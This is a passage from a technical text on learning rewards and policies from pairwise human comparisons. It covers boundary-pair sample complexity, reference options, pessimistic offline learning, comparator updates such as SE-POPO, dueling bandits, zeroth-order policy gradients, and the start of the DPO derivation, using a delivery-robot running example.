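To be sure of the top $k$, the learner must rule out every set of rewards that would produce a different top $k$. Any such set reverses at least one *boundary pair*, which consists of one option inside the top $k$ and one outside. There are $k(n-k)$ of these pairs, so finding the best of ten routes involves nine of the 45 possible pairs. Goldberger and Rudi describe the problem as a game in which a designer distributes the comparisons and an adversary picks the boundary pair that the data would find hardest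 to defend. The designer's best result in this game is a rate $\Gamma^*$, the amount of evidence per comparison against the most plausible wrong answer. As $\delta$ becomes small, the expected number of comparisons must be at least about

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\Gamma^*}.$$

For two options, the rate is $\log 2 + p \log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$. Making the error probability ten times smaller takes about 4 more comparisons at a difference of 4, 21 at a difference of 1, and 1,850 at a difference of 0.1. With many options, most of the comparisons are therefore needed to separate the close options on either side of the boundary. The best allocation can still include other pairs, because they provide indirect evidence about the boundary.

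This allocation depends on the unknown rewards, so the algorithm can't compute it in advance. Instead, it refits the scores and adjusts the allocation after each answer, while still making some comparisons of every pair in case its current estimates are wrong. It stops when reversing any boundary pair would make the observed answers much less likely. Goldberger and Rudi prove that the algorithm's expected number of comparisons matches the lower bound, including the constant factor, as $\delta$ approaches zero.

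At ordinary error levels, the results are mixed. In simulations with $\delta$ = 1%, the algorithm needed fewer comparisons than the earlier methods SEEKS and Active Ranking when the rewards were drawn at random from a fixed range. When the options were spaced 0.1 units apart, the number of comparisons it needed rose with the number of options, while the number SEEKS needed did not. This happened because the algorithm's stopping rule requires more evidence as the estimated rewards spread out. In some cases, SEEKS needed fewer comparisons than even a version of the algorithm that was given the best allocation from the start. Every method found the correct set in every run, which suggests that all of them stop later than necessary.

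### Repeated questions to one person

All these numbers rely on the model's assumption of independent answers. Suppose instead that, because of the operator's memory or mood, any two of her answers about the same pair have a correlation of $\rho$. Then $m$ answers are worth only

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 answers are worth about 9, and no number of answers is worth more than 10. Even for evenly matched options, the margin can't fall below about 1.2 units. A correlation of just 0.02 is enough to put the half-unit margin permanently out of reach.

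Asking many people once each avoids this, but it measures the preferences of a group. With a single operator, the robot can ask about different journeys, so that she has no earlier answer to repeat, and combine her answers using a reward model. Her mood could still make the answers dependent. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of models that allow for dependent answers, reported no known work on how estimates behave in large samples outside the basic model with independent answers.

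Choosing questions adaptively creates another kind of dependence, even if the operator remembers nothing. If the robot stops asking about a route after a few early losses, a route that lost by chance never has its low estimate corrected, while one that won by chance keeps being tested. Jayasinghe and colleagues warn that adaptive selection can bias the estimates, and report an earlier criticism that it inflates the reliability scores used in education. They prove that their own estimates still converge if the learner keeps choosing some pairs at random.

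## What does a reference option add, and which one should be used?

The operator's comparisons of route A with route B don't show whether either is better than waiting at the depot, no matter how many she makes. To show that, she has to compare at least one of the routes with waiting. Waiting then serves as a *reference option*. The robot sets its reward to zero and measures the rewards of the other options relative to it. A reference can also put rewards from different states on one scale. Using a reference for either purpose doesn't reduce the number of answers the robot needs, and a badly chosen reference can increase that number or lead to wrong decisions.

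### A zero and a link

If option 0 is the reference, every other option's reward is its log-odds of beating option 0, so a positive reward means the operator usually prefers that option to the reference. Suppose roadworks lower the rewards of A and B by 3, to −1 and −2, while waiting, the reference, stays at 0. A still beats B 73% of the time, so only comparisons with waiting can show that the robot should now wait.

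The choice of zero also matters when journeys vary in length, as in the earlier example where adding a constant to every step kept the robot away from the customer's door. Learning algorithms assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends, so the reference should be worth the same as a step after the job is done. Suppose the operator compares a minute of driving with a minute parked after a finished delivery, and prefers driving 27% of the time. Driving then has a reward of −1 per minute, so the robot gets the highest total reward by reaching the door quickly.

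Linking solves the earlier problem with states L and R, where A is worth 1 in L and 3 in R but comparisons of A with B look the same in both. If waiting is worth the same in both states, the two waits count as a single option, which joins the two parts of the comparison graph. Comparing A with waiting in each state then puts both rewards on one scale, and the robot turns right. With a hundred such states, one such comparison in each would leave one free constant instead of a hundred.

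### When waiting is worth more in one state

The link depends on an assumption that these comparisons can't test. Let $w_L$ and $w_R$ be the true rewards for waiting. The robot treats both as zero, so its estimate of how much better A is in R than in L is

$$(r_{R,A} - w_R) - (r_{L,A} - w_L) = (r_{R,A} - r_{L,A}) - (w_R - w_L).$$

The error is exactly the difference between the two waits. Suppose R has a charging point, which makes waiting there worth 2.5:

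| State | True reward of A | True reward of waiting | A beats waiting | Inferred reward of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 73% | 1 |
| R | 3 | 2.5 | 62% | 0.5 |

The robot now turns left and earns 1 instead of 3. More answers make it more confident in the mistake, and no test of fit would detect the problem, because the answers within each state fit the model perfectly. The operator could reveal the error by comparing a wait in L with a wait in R, since she would prefer the wait in R 92% of the time. She could also add a second reference, such as handing the parcel to a courier. If the difference in value between the two references is not the same in L and R, at least one reference has changed in value. This check fails if both change by the same amount.

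A good link is therefore an option whose consequences don't depend on the learner's state. Waiting is risky if the operator judges everything that follows, because what follows depends on where the robot waited. Cancelling the delivery and refunding the customer would be safer. A suitable link is hard to find for language models, where each prompt is a state, because how good a reply is depends on the prompt. For example, "I can't answer that" is a good reply to a request for help with a crime but is useless to someone who wants a soup recipe.

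### Comparing everything with one option

If one of ten options is the reference, comparing it with each of the others involves nine pairs, while comparing all ten with one another involves 45. The work depends on the number of answers collected, so having fewer pairs doesn't by itself reduce it.

Suppose $K$ options, including the reference, have nearly equal rewards, and the operator gives $N$ answers. Each answer then carries information of 1/4. In the *star* design, she compares every option only with the reference, so each pair gets $N/(K-1)$ answers:

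$$\mathrm{var}(\hat r_i - \hat r_0) = \frac{4(K-1)}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{var}(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) = \frac{8(K-1)}{N}.$$

The second variance is twice the first because it adds the independent errors of two comparisons with the reference.

If she spreads her answers evenly over all the pairs instead, each gets $m = 2N/(K(K-1))$. The direct line between two options has a weight of $m/4$. Each of the other $K-2$ options also provides a two-step path between them, with half that weight. Like conductances in a circuit, the weights add up:

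$$\frac{m}{4} + (K-2)\,\frac{m}{8} = \frac{Km}{8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{var}(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) = \frac{8}{Km} = \frac{4(K-1)}{N}$$

for every difference, including those with the reference. With ten options and 900 answers, the two designs compare as follows:

| Design | Answers per pair | Margin against the reference | Margin between two other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 100 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
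| All pairs | 20 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The star estimates differences from the reference no more precisely than the other design does, and it would need 1,800 answers to match that design on differences between the other options. Even a robot that only needs differences from the reference should mix the two designs. Using about half of the 900 answers for comparisons with the reference, and the rest for comparisons among the other nine options, lowers the variance of the estimated differences from the reference from 0.040 to 0.031.

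The same factor of two appears in the theory in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). A matrix records how often each pair meets, and its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is low when some combination of rewards is poorly measured. For $d$ options, this eigenvalue is $2/(d-1)$ with all pairs and $1/(d-1)$ with a star. Both designs achieve the best possible growth in worst-case error, with the total squared error over all the rewards rising as $d^2/n$ for $n$ comparisons. For a chain or a ring, it rises at least as fast as $d^3/n$. Chains were the best design for widely spaced options, but they work badly when the options are close. With ten near-equal options, the variance of the estimated difference between the two ends of a chain is nine times that with all pairs. *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (2024) reports a similar ranking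 of designs when people say by how much one item beats another. Comparing all pairs is the most precise, the star comes close, and the item at the star's centre is estimated more precisely than the items around it.

These figures assume that the reference is about as good as the other options. If it is three units worse, each comparison with it carries information of 0.045 instead of 0.25, because the reference almost always loses. The variance of the estimated difference between two other options is then about 11 times $4(K-1)/N$ instead of twice. Waiting may therefore be a natural zero for the robot but a poor reference for comparing two good routes.

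The star is still preferable when options arrive one at a time. If the city opens an eleventh route, 100 comparisons with the reference give an estimate as precise as the other ten-option figures in the table, even if some older routes have closed. The earlier estimates don't change, but the operator's view of the reference has to stay the same too. If she comes to dislike waiting in winter, the routes she judges then will look better relative to those she judged in summer.

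### Learners that assume the worst

Sometimes the robot has to learn from a fixed set of old comparisons, with no chance to ask for more. In this setting, known as offline learning, a poorly tested option can look good by luck. Suppose most of the old comparisons involve the main road, and the data give these leads over it:

| Route | Estimated lead | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0 | 0 |
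| Side street | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Canal path | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 |

A robot that picks the route with the highest estimated value takes the canal path. A *pessimistic* robot scores each route by its lowest plausible value and takes the side street.

This works only because the table gives each route's reward relative to the main road's. The comparisons fit equally well if the same constant is added to all three rewards, so only the robot's assumptions limit how low each route's own reward could plausibly be. That shared uncertainty can be large enough to hide the differences estimated from the data.

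Zhu, Jordan and Jiao give a small example in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Two actions have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The first feature is the same for both, so comparing them reveals only the second weight. The pessimistic value of an action with features $\phi$ is

$$(\phi - v)^\top \hat\theta \;-\; f\,\big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi - v)\big\|,$$

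where $\hat\theta$ contains the estimated weights, $\Sigma$ records how much the compared pairs differed in each feature, $\lambda$ is a small regularisation constant and $f$ sets the strength of the penalty. The vector $v$ is the reference. Without it, and with $\lambda$ = 0.01, the two actions have penalties of 10.05 and 10.00 times $f$, and both grow without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $v$ = (1, 0), the second action's own features, the penalties are 0.995 and 0. The first action then has to show a lead large enough to cover its uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$, so that the data cover more of the differences from it.

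Subtracting a reference doesn't change the best policy under any single reward function. It matters only because a pessimistic learner evaluates policies under many reward functions at once. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the subtraction for the same reason, since the uncertainty is about preferences between two trajectories and not the reward of one. Zhu and colleagues also show that pessimism can be necessary, using a problem with four actions. A learner that acts on the maximum likelihood estimate falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has, while the pessimistic learner's shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

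For whole trajectories, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the reference vector with a reference distribution $\mu$ over trajectories. Their algorithm first fits a reward function by maximum likelihood. It then keeps the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all reward functions that explain the answers almost as well, and chooses the policy

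$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\, \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}[r(\tau)] \Big),$$

where $J(\pi; r)$ is the policy's expected return under $r$.

Zhan and colleagues recommend taking $\mu$ from the data. With this choice, the policy that produced the data scores exactly zero under every reward function in the set, so the chosen policy's worst score can't be below zero. If the true reward is in the set, which holds with high probability, the chosen policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data. How much better it is depends on how well the comparisons cover the difference between the reference and a better policy. Finding the chosen policy exactly is computationally hard in general, although they describe a workable approximation. *Toward Conservative Planning from Preferences in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes a more tractable algorithm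 that starts from any baseline policy and improves on it.

### Updating the comparator

If a learner can request new comparisons, a fixed reference becomes less competitive as the learner improves. When a language model is trained with fresh comparisons, the current policy usually supplies one response to each prompt, and a second policy, here called the comparator, supplies the other. Several earlier algorithms used the starting model as the comparator throughout training.

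Suppose the current policy's response is 5 units better than the comparator's, and the best possible response is 7 units better. These responses beat the comparator 99.3% and 99.9% of the time, so the comparisons hardly distinguish them. If the current policy's own response becomes the comparator, the best response wins 88% of the time, and the difference is easy to detect. If the comparator is $R_{\max}$ units worse, where $R_{\max}$ is the full range of rewards, converting win rates into rewards multiplies any error in the win rates by about $e^{R_{\max}}$.

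Chen and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called SE-POPO, which divides training into about $R_{\max}$ intervals and keeps the comparator fixed within each one. The first comparator is the starting model. In each interval, the learner looks for a policy that beats the comparator as often as possible, and that policy becomes the next comparator.

Even a weak comparator is good enough for one step. If the best response is 8 units ahead of the comparator, it wins almost every time. After enough comparisons, the learner has a policy that wins nearly as often, say 90% of the time, which means it leads the comparator by 2.2 units. This policy becomes the new comparator, which is less than 6 units behind the best response. Each interval narrows the gap by at least some fixed amount, so the number of intervals only has to grow in proportion to the range.

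Once the comparator is close behind, win rates convert cheaply into rewards. Let $y^*$ be the best response, $y'$ the comparator's, and $y$ a response that is at most one unit better than $y'$. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$r(y^*) - r(y) \;\le\; 20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^* \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big].$$

The factor in front is now proportional to the range instead of exponential in it.

SE-POPO also adds a different exploration bonus. Earlier methods favored policies that might have a high reward, while SE-POPO favors policies that might have a high win rate against the comparator. A win rate can't exceed 1, so assuming that an untested response is extremely good adds little to the bonus.

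With $d$ features, the algorithm needs on the order of $d R_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring logarithms, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's expected reward. This was the first such bound that didn't grow exponentially with the range $R_{\max}$, but doubling the range still multiplies the bound by 128. $R_{\max}^7$ doesn't fall below $e^{R_{\max}}$ until $R_{\max}$ reaches about 21.5, where the weaker option would win roughly one comparison in two billion. The theorem also assumes that each win probability is a weighted sum of known features, which the logistic function generally isn't, though Chen and colleagues extend the result to a wider class of models. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding what causes the exponential growth than for estimating how many comparisons a developer should plan to collect.

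In their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model giving the answers in place of people. They compared SE-POPO with two other methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. Iterative DPO relies on the policy's own randomness to try new responses, and XPO adds a bonus based on reward. These are the win rates after the third round:

| Method | New prompts, same source | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2, different judge |
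|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% |

The last column corrects for response length, which matters because XPO and SE-POPO both produced slightly longer responses than DPO. SE-POPO led in every column, but its lead over XPO was less than one percentage point when the judge was the same as in training.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the choice of comparator by running iterative DPO twice, once with both responses from the current policy and once with the second response from the starting model. After two rounds, the win rates against the starting model were nearly equal, at 87.0% and 86.8%. In the third round, the first run rose to 91.2% and the second to 89.4%. This fits the theory, since the starting model became less useful as a comparator once the policy could beat it most of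 the time. The difference is modest, however, and the judge was simulated.

Replacing the comparator also changes the zero point of the scale, so a score of 1 against the third comparator isn't equivalent to a score of 1 against the first. A developer who needs a common scale can compare each new comparator with the previous one and add up the gaps, as with the intermediate options in the last section, but the errors in those gaps also add up.

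### Rewards that level off above the reference

A reference can also define what counts as good enough. In standard language model training, a response that beats the reference 99.9% of the time has a reward 2.3 units higher than one that beats it 99% of the time. The trained policy therefore shifts towards the first response as strongly as it would for any other gap of 2.3 units, even though a person might barely notice the difference and the reward model's estimate of it may be wrong.

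Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose replacing the reward with

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of a reference response to the prompt $x$. This is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference. Far below the reference, $u$ rises almost one for one with the reward. Above it, $u$ soon levels off:

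| Lead over the reference | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed reward | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 |

The formula follows from a definition of the goal. A response counts as good if it would beat the reference, and the goal is to sample from the starting model's distribution restricted to good responses. By Bayes' rule, the target policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Standard training penalises departures from $\pi_0$, and its optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\gamma = 1$, the two policies match if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability of being good. Other values of $\gamma$ make the preference for good responses stronger or weaker. In the example above, the raw reward multiplies the relative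 probability of the 99.9% response by 10, and the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01.

The reference is essential here because the transformation is nonlinear. Without it, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores would shift responses to a steeper or flatter part of the curve. Subtracting the reference response's score removes that constant.

Summing transformed rewards instead of raw ones also changes how a learner combines goals. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw log-odds add up to 4.39 for both responses. If the judgements are independent, the first response has an 81% chance of being good on both properties and the second has a 45% chance, so the sum of the transformed rewards favours the first.

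For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's own responses to each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". Models trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons than models trained on the raw one at every distance from the starting model. They also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Both judges in these tests were language models. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference, since it doesn't change which response to a prompt has the highest reward. Applying the curve with zero as the reference for every prompt worsened the results.

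The transformation changes the learner's objective rather than just measuring the reward more accurately. Under the raw reward, an even gamble between +4 and −4 is as good as a certain 0. Under the transformed reward, the gamble is worth −2.02, less than the certain outcome's −0.69. That suits a developer who wants few bad responses, but it would be a mistake for a delivery robot whose operator values outcomes in proportion to their log-odds.

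### Subtracting a reference across prompts

Developers also use reward models to choose training data from responses to many prompts. The free constant for each prompt then matters, because it can move all the responses to one prompt above or below those to another. An obvious remedy is *reference centring*, which subtracts from each response's score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt.

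Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether this helps. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with four responses to each prompt and human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored the responses, and the 30% with the highest scores were selected. With raw scores, the selected responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33. Random selection would average 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings themselves would average 3.73.

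Centring lowered the average rating for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The responses it added to the selection averaged 2.65 to 2.92, while those it removed averaged 3.15 to 3.31. Some prompts had better responses than others, and centring removed much of the models' information about which prompts these were. Centring repeats the robot's mistake with the charging point because it treats the reference responses as equally good for every prompt. Less drastic corrections, which estimated the weight of the reference score from the data, brought no clear gain over raw scores either.

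The three of the six models trained only on pairwise comparisons lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. The constants they had learned for each prompt were therefore informative, although their training objective did not fix them. This may not hold for other networks or datasets. Centring also lowered the share of selected responses that followed explicit instructions in a second dataset, and it lowered the quality of selected news summaries for five of the six models. But a preliminary test found no difference between language models trained on the raw and the centred selections, so the practical harm remains uncertain.

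Ratings can link the prompts more directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models on HelpSteer with and without the average rating of each prompt's responses as a target. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with this target selected responses rated 0.12 points higher, although it ranked responses to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%).

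## How can a learner act on comparisons where it would have used rewards?

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses a numerical reward after each action, but the operator only says which of two options is better. The learner has to compute a substitute for the reward from her answers, such as an estimated reward or a count of wins. Which substitutes are safe depends on the link function and on how random the environment is.

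### Fitting a reward model first

The most direct substitute is an estimated reward. The robot records pairs of journeys, the operator compares the two journeys in each pair, and a reward model $\hat r$ is fitted to her answers. The model scores each step of a journey, and training uses the same loss as before, with the journeys' total scores in place of the scores of single options. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses $\hat r(s,a)$ as the reward. A common choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they led to higher scores than expected, and limits how far each update can change the policy.

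Once the model is fitted, the robot can practise in a simulator for millions of steps without any more comparisons. Chance events cause no special difficulty, because the model scores a morning arrival and an evening arrival on the canal path separately, and the algorithm weights each score by how often that arrival occurs. The Preference-to-Reward interface of Wang, Liu and Jin similarly uses comparisons in place of rewards, with proven guarantees.

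This approach assumes that the answers follow a known link function and that the network can represent the true reward. The scores must also be accurate for the journeys that the trained policy makes. This is hard to ensure because the algorithm searches for high scores, and some high scores are errors. Suppose 100 journeys are equally good, and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score will then be about 1.25 units too high on average. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, add that developers have no true reward to test the model against, and that some reward functions that explain the answers make it hard to learn a good policy.

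Developers of language models limit the damage with a penalty for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the policy maximises the average of

$$\hat r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Making a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy costs $2.3\beta$ units.

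### Counting wins as rewards

A learner can also skip the reward model and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The simplest setting for this is the *multi-armed bandit*, where the learner chooses repeatedly from the same options and no choice affects the next. Many algorithms solve this problem when each choice earns a numerical reward. One of the best known, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options it has tried less.

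Wins are harder to use than ordinary rewards because they depend on the opponent. If the robot tries route B only against waiting, and route A only against itself, B wins 73% of the time and A wins 50%. An algorithm that compared these averages would choose B, even if A is the better route.

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2018), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, offer three ways around this. They assume that the options' values lie between 0 and 1 and that the link is linear, so an option worth $v$ beats one worth $u$ with probability $(1 + v - u)/2$. Against a fixed mix of opponents with an average value of $\bar u$, its win rate is

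$$\frac{1 + v - \bar u}{2}.$$

Whether an option wins is then a noisy measurement of half its value plus a constant that is the same for every option, so an ordinary bandit algorithm can use the result as a reward.

A method's *regret* measures its performance by adding up, over all rounds, how far the average value of the two chosen options falls below the value of the best one. Both options count because a user may be given both. For example, a search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and see which method's results the user clicks.

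Their first method, Doubler, keeps the mix of opponents fixed for a while. It divides the rounds into epochs of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A bandit algorithm picks the right-hand option, and Doubler draws the left-hand option at random from those that the algorithm picked in the previous epoch. The left side therefore loses as much per round as the right side did one epoch earlier. With UCB as the bandit algorithm, the regret after $T$ rounds grows no faster than

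$$(\log T)^2 \sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between option $i$ and the best one. Ordinary UCB, which sees numerical rewards, has $\log T$ in place of its square. Doubler also works with infinitely many options if they have a suitable structure, such as values that are a weighted sum of known features.

MultiSBM removes the extra logarithm when the number of options is finite. It runs a separate bandit algorithm for each option. The right-hand option in one round becomes the left-hand option in the next, and the algorithm assigned to that option chooses what to compare it with, so each algorithm always works with the same left-hand option. Good options on the right soon appear on the left, so the best option's algorithm gets most of the rounds and learns quickly. This keeps the total regret with $K$ options from being $K$ times that of a single algorithm. Ailon and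 colleagues prove that, over a long run, the regret matches that of ordinary UCB up to a constant factor. The result requires bandit algorithms that rarely overplay a bad option, which UCB achieves with a slightly larger bonus.

Sparring runs just two bandit algorithms, one to choose each option in a comparison. The algorithm whose option wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Each algorithm faces an opponent that is also learning, so guarantees that assume a stable environment don't apply, and Ailon and colleagues could only conjecture that the regret stays low. In their simulations, Sparring had the lowest regret in all 16 settings. These had six options and up to 32,000 rounds, and included logistic links and win rates estimated from a real search engine.

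None of the three methods uses the link function in its calculations, so each can run unchanged on Bradley-Terry answers. Against a fixed mix of opponents, the option with the highest reward still has the highest win rate. But win rates no longer change in proportion to rewards, so the proofs for the linear link don't apply directly. Ailon and colleagues extend the MultiSBM guarantee to the ratio form of the model for strengths between $1/\gamma$ and 1. In the extended guarantee, $\gamma$ affects only the terms that become negligible over a long run.

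### Working backwards through several decisions

These bandit methods don't account for the effect of an action on the next state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) handles sequences of decisions by starting with the last one. In each state, its algorithm compares the available actions until one has a win rate reliably above 50% against every other. It then moves back one decision and compares the actions there, following each with the actions it has already chosen for later decisions.

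The steep route A drains the robot's battery. At the last decision, A wins the comparison if the battery still has charge; otherwise, the robot can only wait. At the first decision, the robot therefore compares "A, then wait", which has a return of 2, to "B, then A", which has a return of 3. "B, then A" wins, and the robot has found the best policy without estimating a reward.

When outcomes depend on chance, comparisons of single journeys can favour the action with the lower expected return, as an earlier example showed. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare batches of journeys, and assume that a judge can tell without error which batch has the higher average return. They also assume finite numbers of states and actions, and a single policy that is best from every state. The robot must be able to reach every state, and the algorithm tries different earlier decisions so that it visits each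 state often enough.

### The trap of maximising the duel

It is tempting to treat a pair of policies as one large action and the result of their duel as its reward. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could then choose both policies. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, prove that this fails whenever the policies differ in value. If $V(\pi)$ is a policy's expected return, the algorithm maximises

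$$V(\pi_1) - V(\pi_2),$$

which is largest when $\pi_1$ is the best policy and $\pi_2$ is the worst. An algorithm that is good at its task therefore learns to offer that pair.

At the depot, route A beats waiting 88% of the time but beats itself only 50% of the time. A learner rewarded whenever the first option wins will therefore settle on offering A first and waiting second. That pair has an average value of 1, whereas offering A twice would give an average of 2, so the learner's regret grows by one unit every round.

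The learner still finds the best policy, which is the first of the pair. If the operator only compares simulated journeys on a screen, the main drawback is that lopsided comparisons provide little information. But a chatbot that shows two replies to every question would keep giving its users one bad reply. Sparring avoids this problem because a separate algorithm chooses the second option and is also rewarded for winning.

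To fix this, Kausik and colleagues propose running only policies that could still be the best. Their learner keeps a set of models of the task that fit the answers so far, along with every policy that is optimal under at least one of those models. It then runs the two of these policies whose difference in value is most uncertain. Suppose the data have ruled out waiting, and A's lead over B could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. The learner compares A with B until it can rule one out, and then offers the remaining route as both options.

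With this method, the average regret per round shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof holds even when the reward depends on everything that has happened so far, for example if a reader's irritation builds up over a long text. It assumes that the true reward and transition probabilities belong to known classes, and that neither the link function nor its inverse is too steep. The learner also has to search over policies and plausible models, which quickly becomes impractical as problems grow.

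### Comparing a policy with a slightly changed copy

The earlier Sign-SZPO algorithm used comparisons to learn whether a small change improved the policy. A learner that knows the link function can also estimate the size of the improvement. Zhang and Ying's zeroth-order policy gradient, ZPG, does this. Like Sign-SZPO, it creates a second policy by adding $\mu v$ to the policy's $d$ adjustable numbers, $\theta$, where $v$ is a random direction of length 1. It then takes four steps:

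1. Run both policies to produce $N$ pairs of trajectories.
2. Ask $M$ judges about each pair and record the share $p_n$ who prefer the second policy's trajectory. Keep this share slightly away from 0 and 1, so that its log-odds are finite.
3. Convert each share into a reward difference with the inverse link, and average the differences over the $N$ pairs.
4. Multiply the average by $d/\mu$ and move $\theta$ along $v$ by an amount proportional to the result.

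The average in step 3 estimates the difference between the two policies' values:

$$V(\theta + \mu v) - V(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sigma^{-1}(p_n).$$

Dividing by $\mu$ turns this difference into a slope. The factor $d$ corrects for the fact that a step along a random direction captures, on average, only $1/d$ of the direction of steepest improvement. The learner thus replaces the reward with a local estimate of how the policy's value changes, and never builds a general reward function.

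Several judges must see the same pair because the inverse link has to be applied to each pair separately. Suppose the current policy always earns 0. The changed policy takes a ferry, which earns 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, so it is better by 0.25 on average. A large panel would show differences of 4 and −1 for the individual pairs, and their average would be correct. But if one judge saw each pair and the learner pooled the answers, the ferry would win

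$$0.25 \times 98.2\% + 0.75 \times 26.9\% = 44.7\%$$

of comparisons. The log-odds of 44.7% are −0.21, so the policy would move in the wrong direction.

A small panel also causes errors when all the judges agree. If two trajectories differ by 3 units, ten judges are unanimous about 62% of the time. Under the limits Zhang and Ying suggest for the shares, the learner then records the largest difference the range of returns allows, which could be 20 units.

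They bound the average squared length of the gradient $\nabla V$ after $T$ rounds, ignoring constants, by

$$\frac{Hd}{T} + \frac{d^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt M} + \frac{H d^{3/2}}{\sqrt N},$$

where $H$ is the number of decisions in an episode. More rounds reduce the first term, more judges per pair the second, and more pairs the third. The distance $\mu$ has to be moderate. If it is too small, step 4 magnifies the errors in the panels' answers, and if it is too large, the difference no longer describes the slope at the current policy.

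The total number of answers needed to bring the bound down to $\varepsilon$ grows as $d^8H^3/\varepsilon^5$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling $d$, the number of adjustable parameters, therefore multiplies the total by 256. As with Sign-SZPO, the guarantee covers only local improvement, but the method works with random transitions and with returns that aren't sums of rewards. It requires a known link function whose inverse isn't too steep over the possible range of differences, and a policy value that varies smoothly with $\theta$.

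A variant called ZBCPG changes only some of the policy's parameters at a time, so several learners can work in parallel. In simulations, using more learners sped up training but left fewer judges for each pair and led to a worse final policy.

### Direct preference optimisation

With the penalty for leaving the reference policy, a language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this fact to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out the derivation, which starts from the best policy for a known reward $r$:

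$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

To see why this policy is best, substitute it into the penalised objective. For one prompt, any policy $\pi$ then achieves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The expectation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policies are identical, so the objective is highest at $\pi = \pi_r$.

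Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term can't be computed in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. The term cancels, leaving a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the reference policy:

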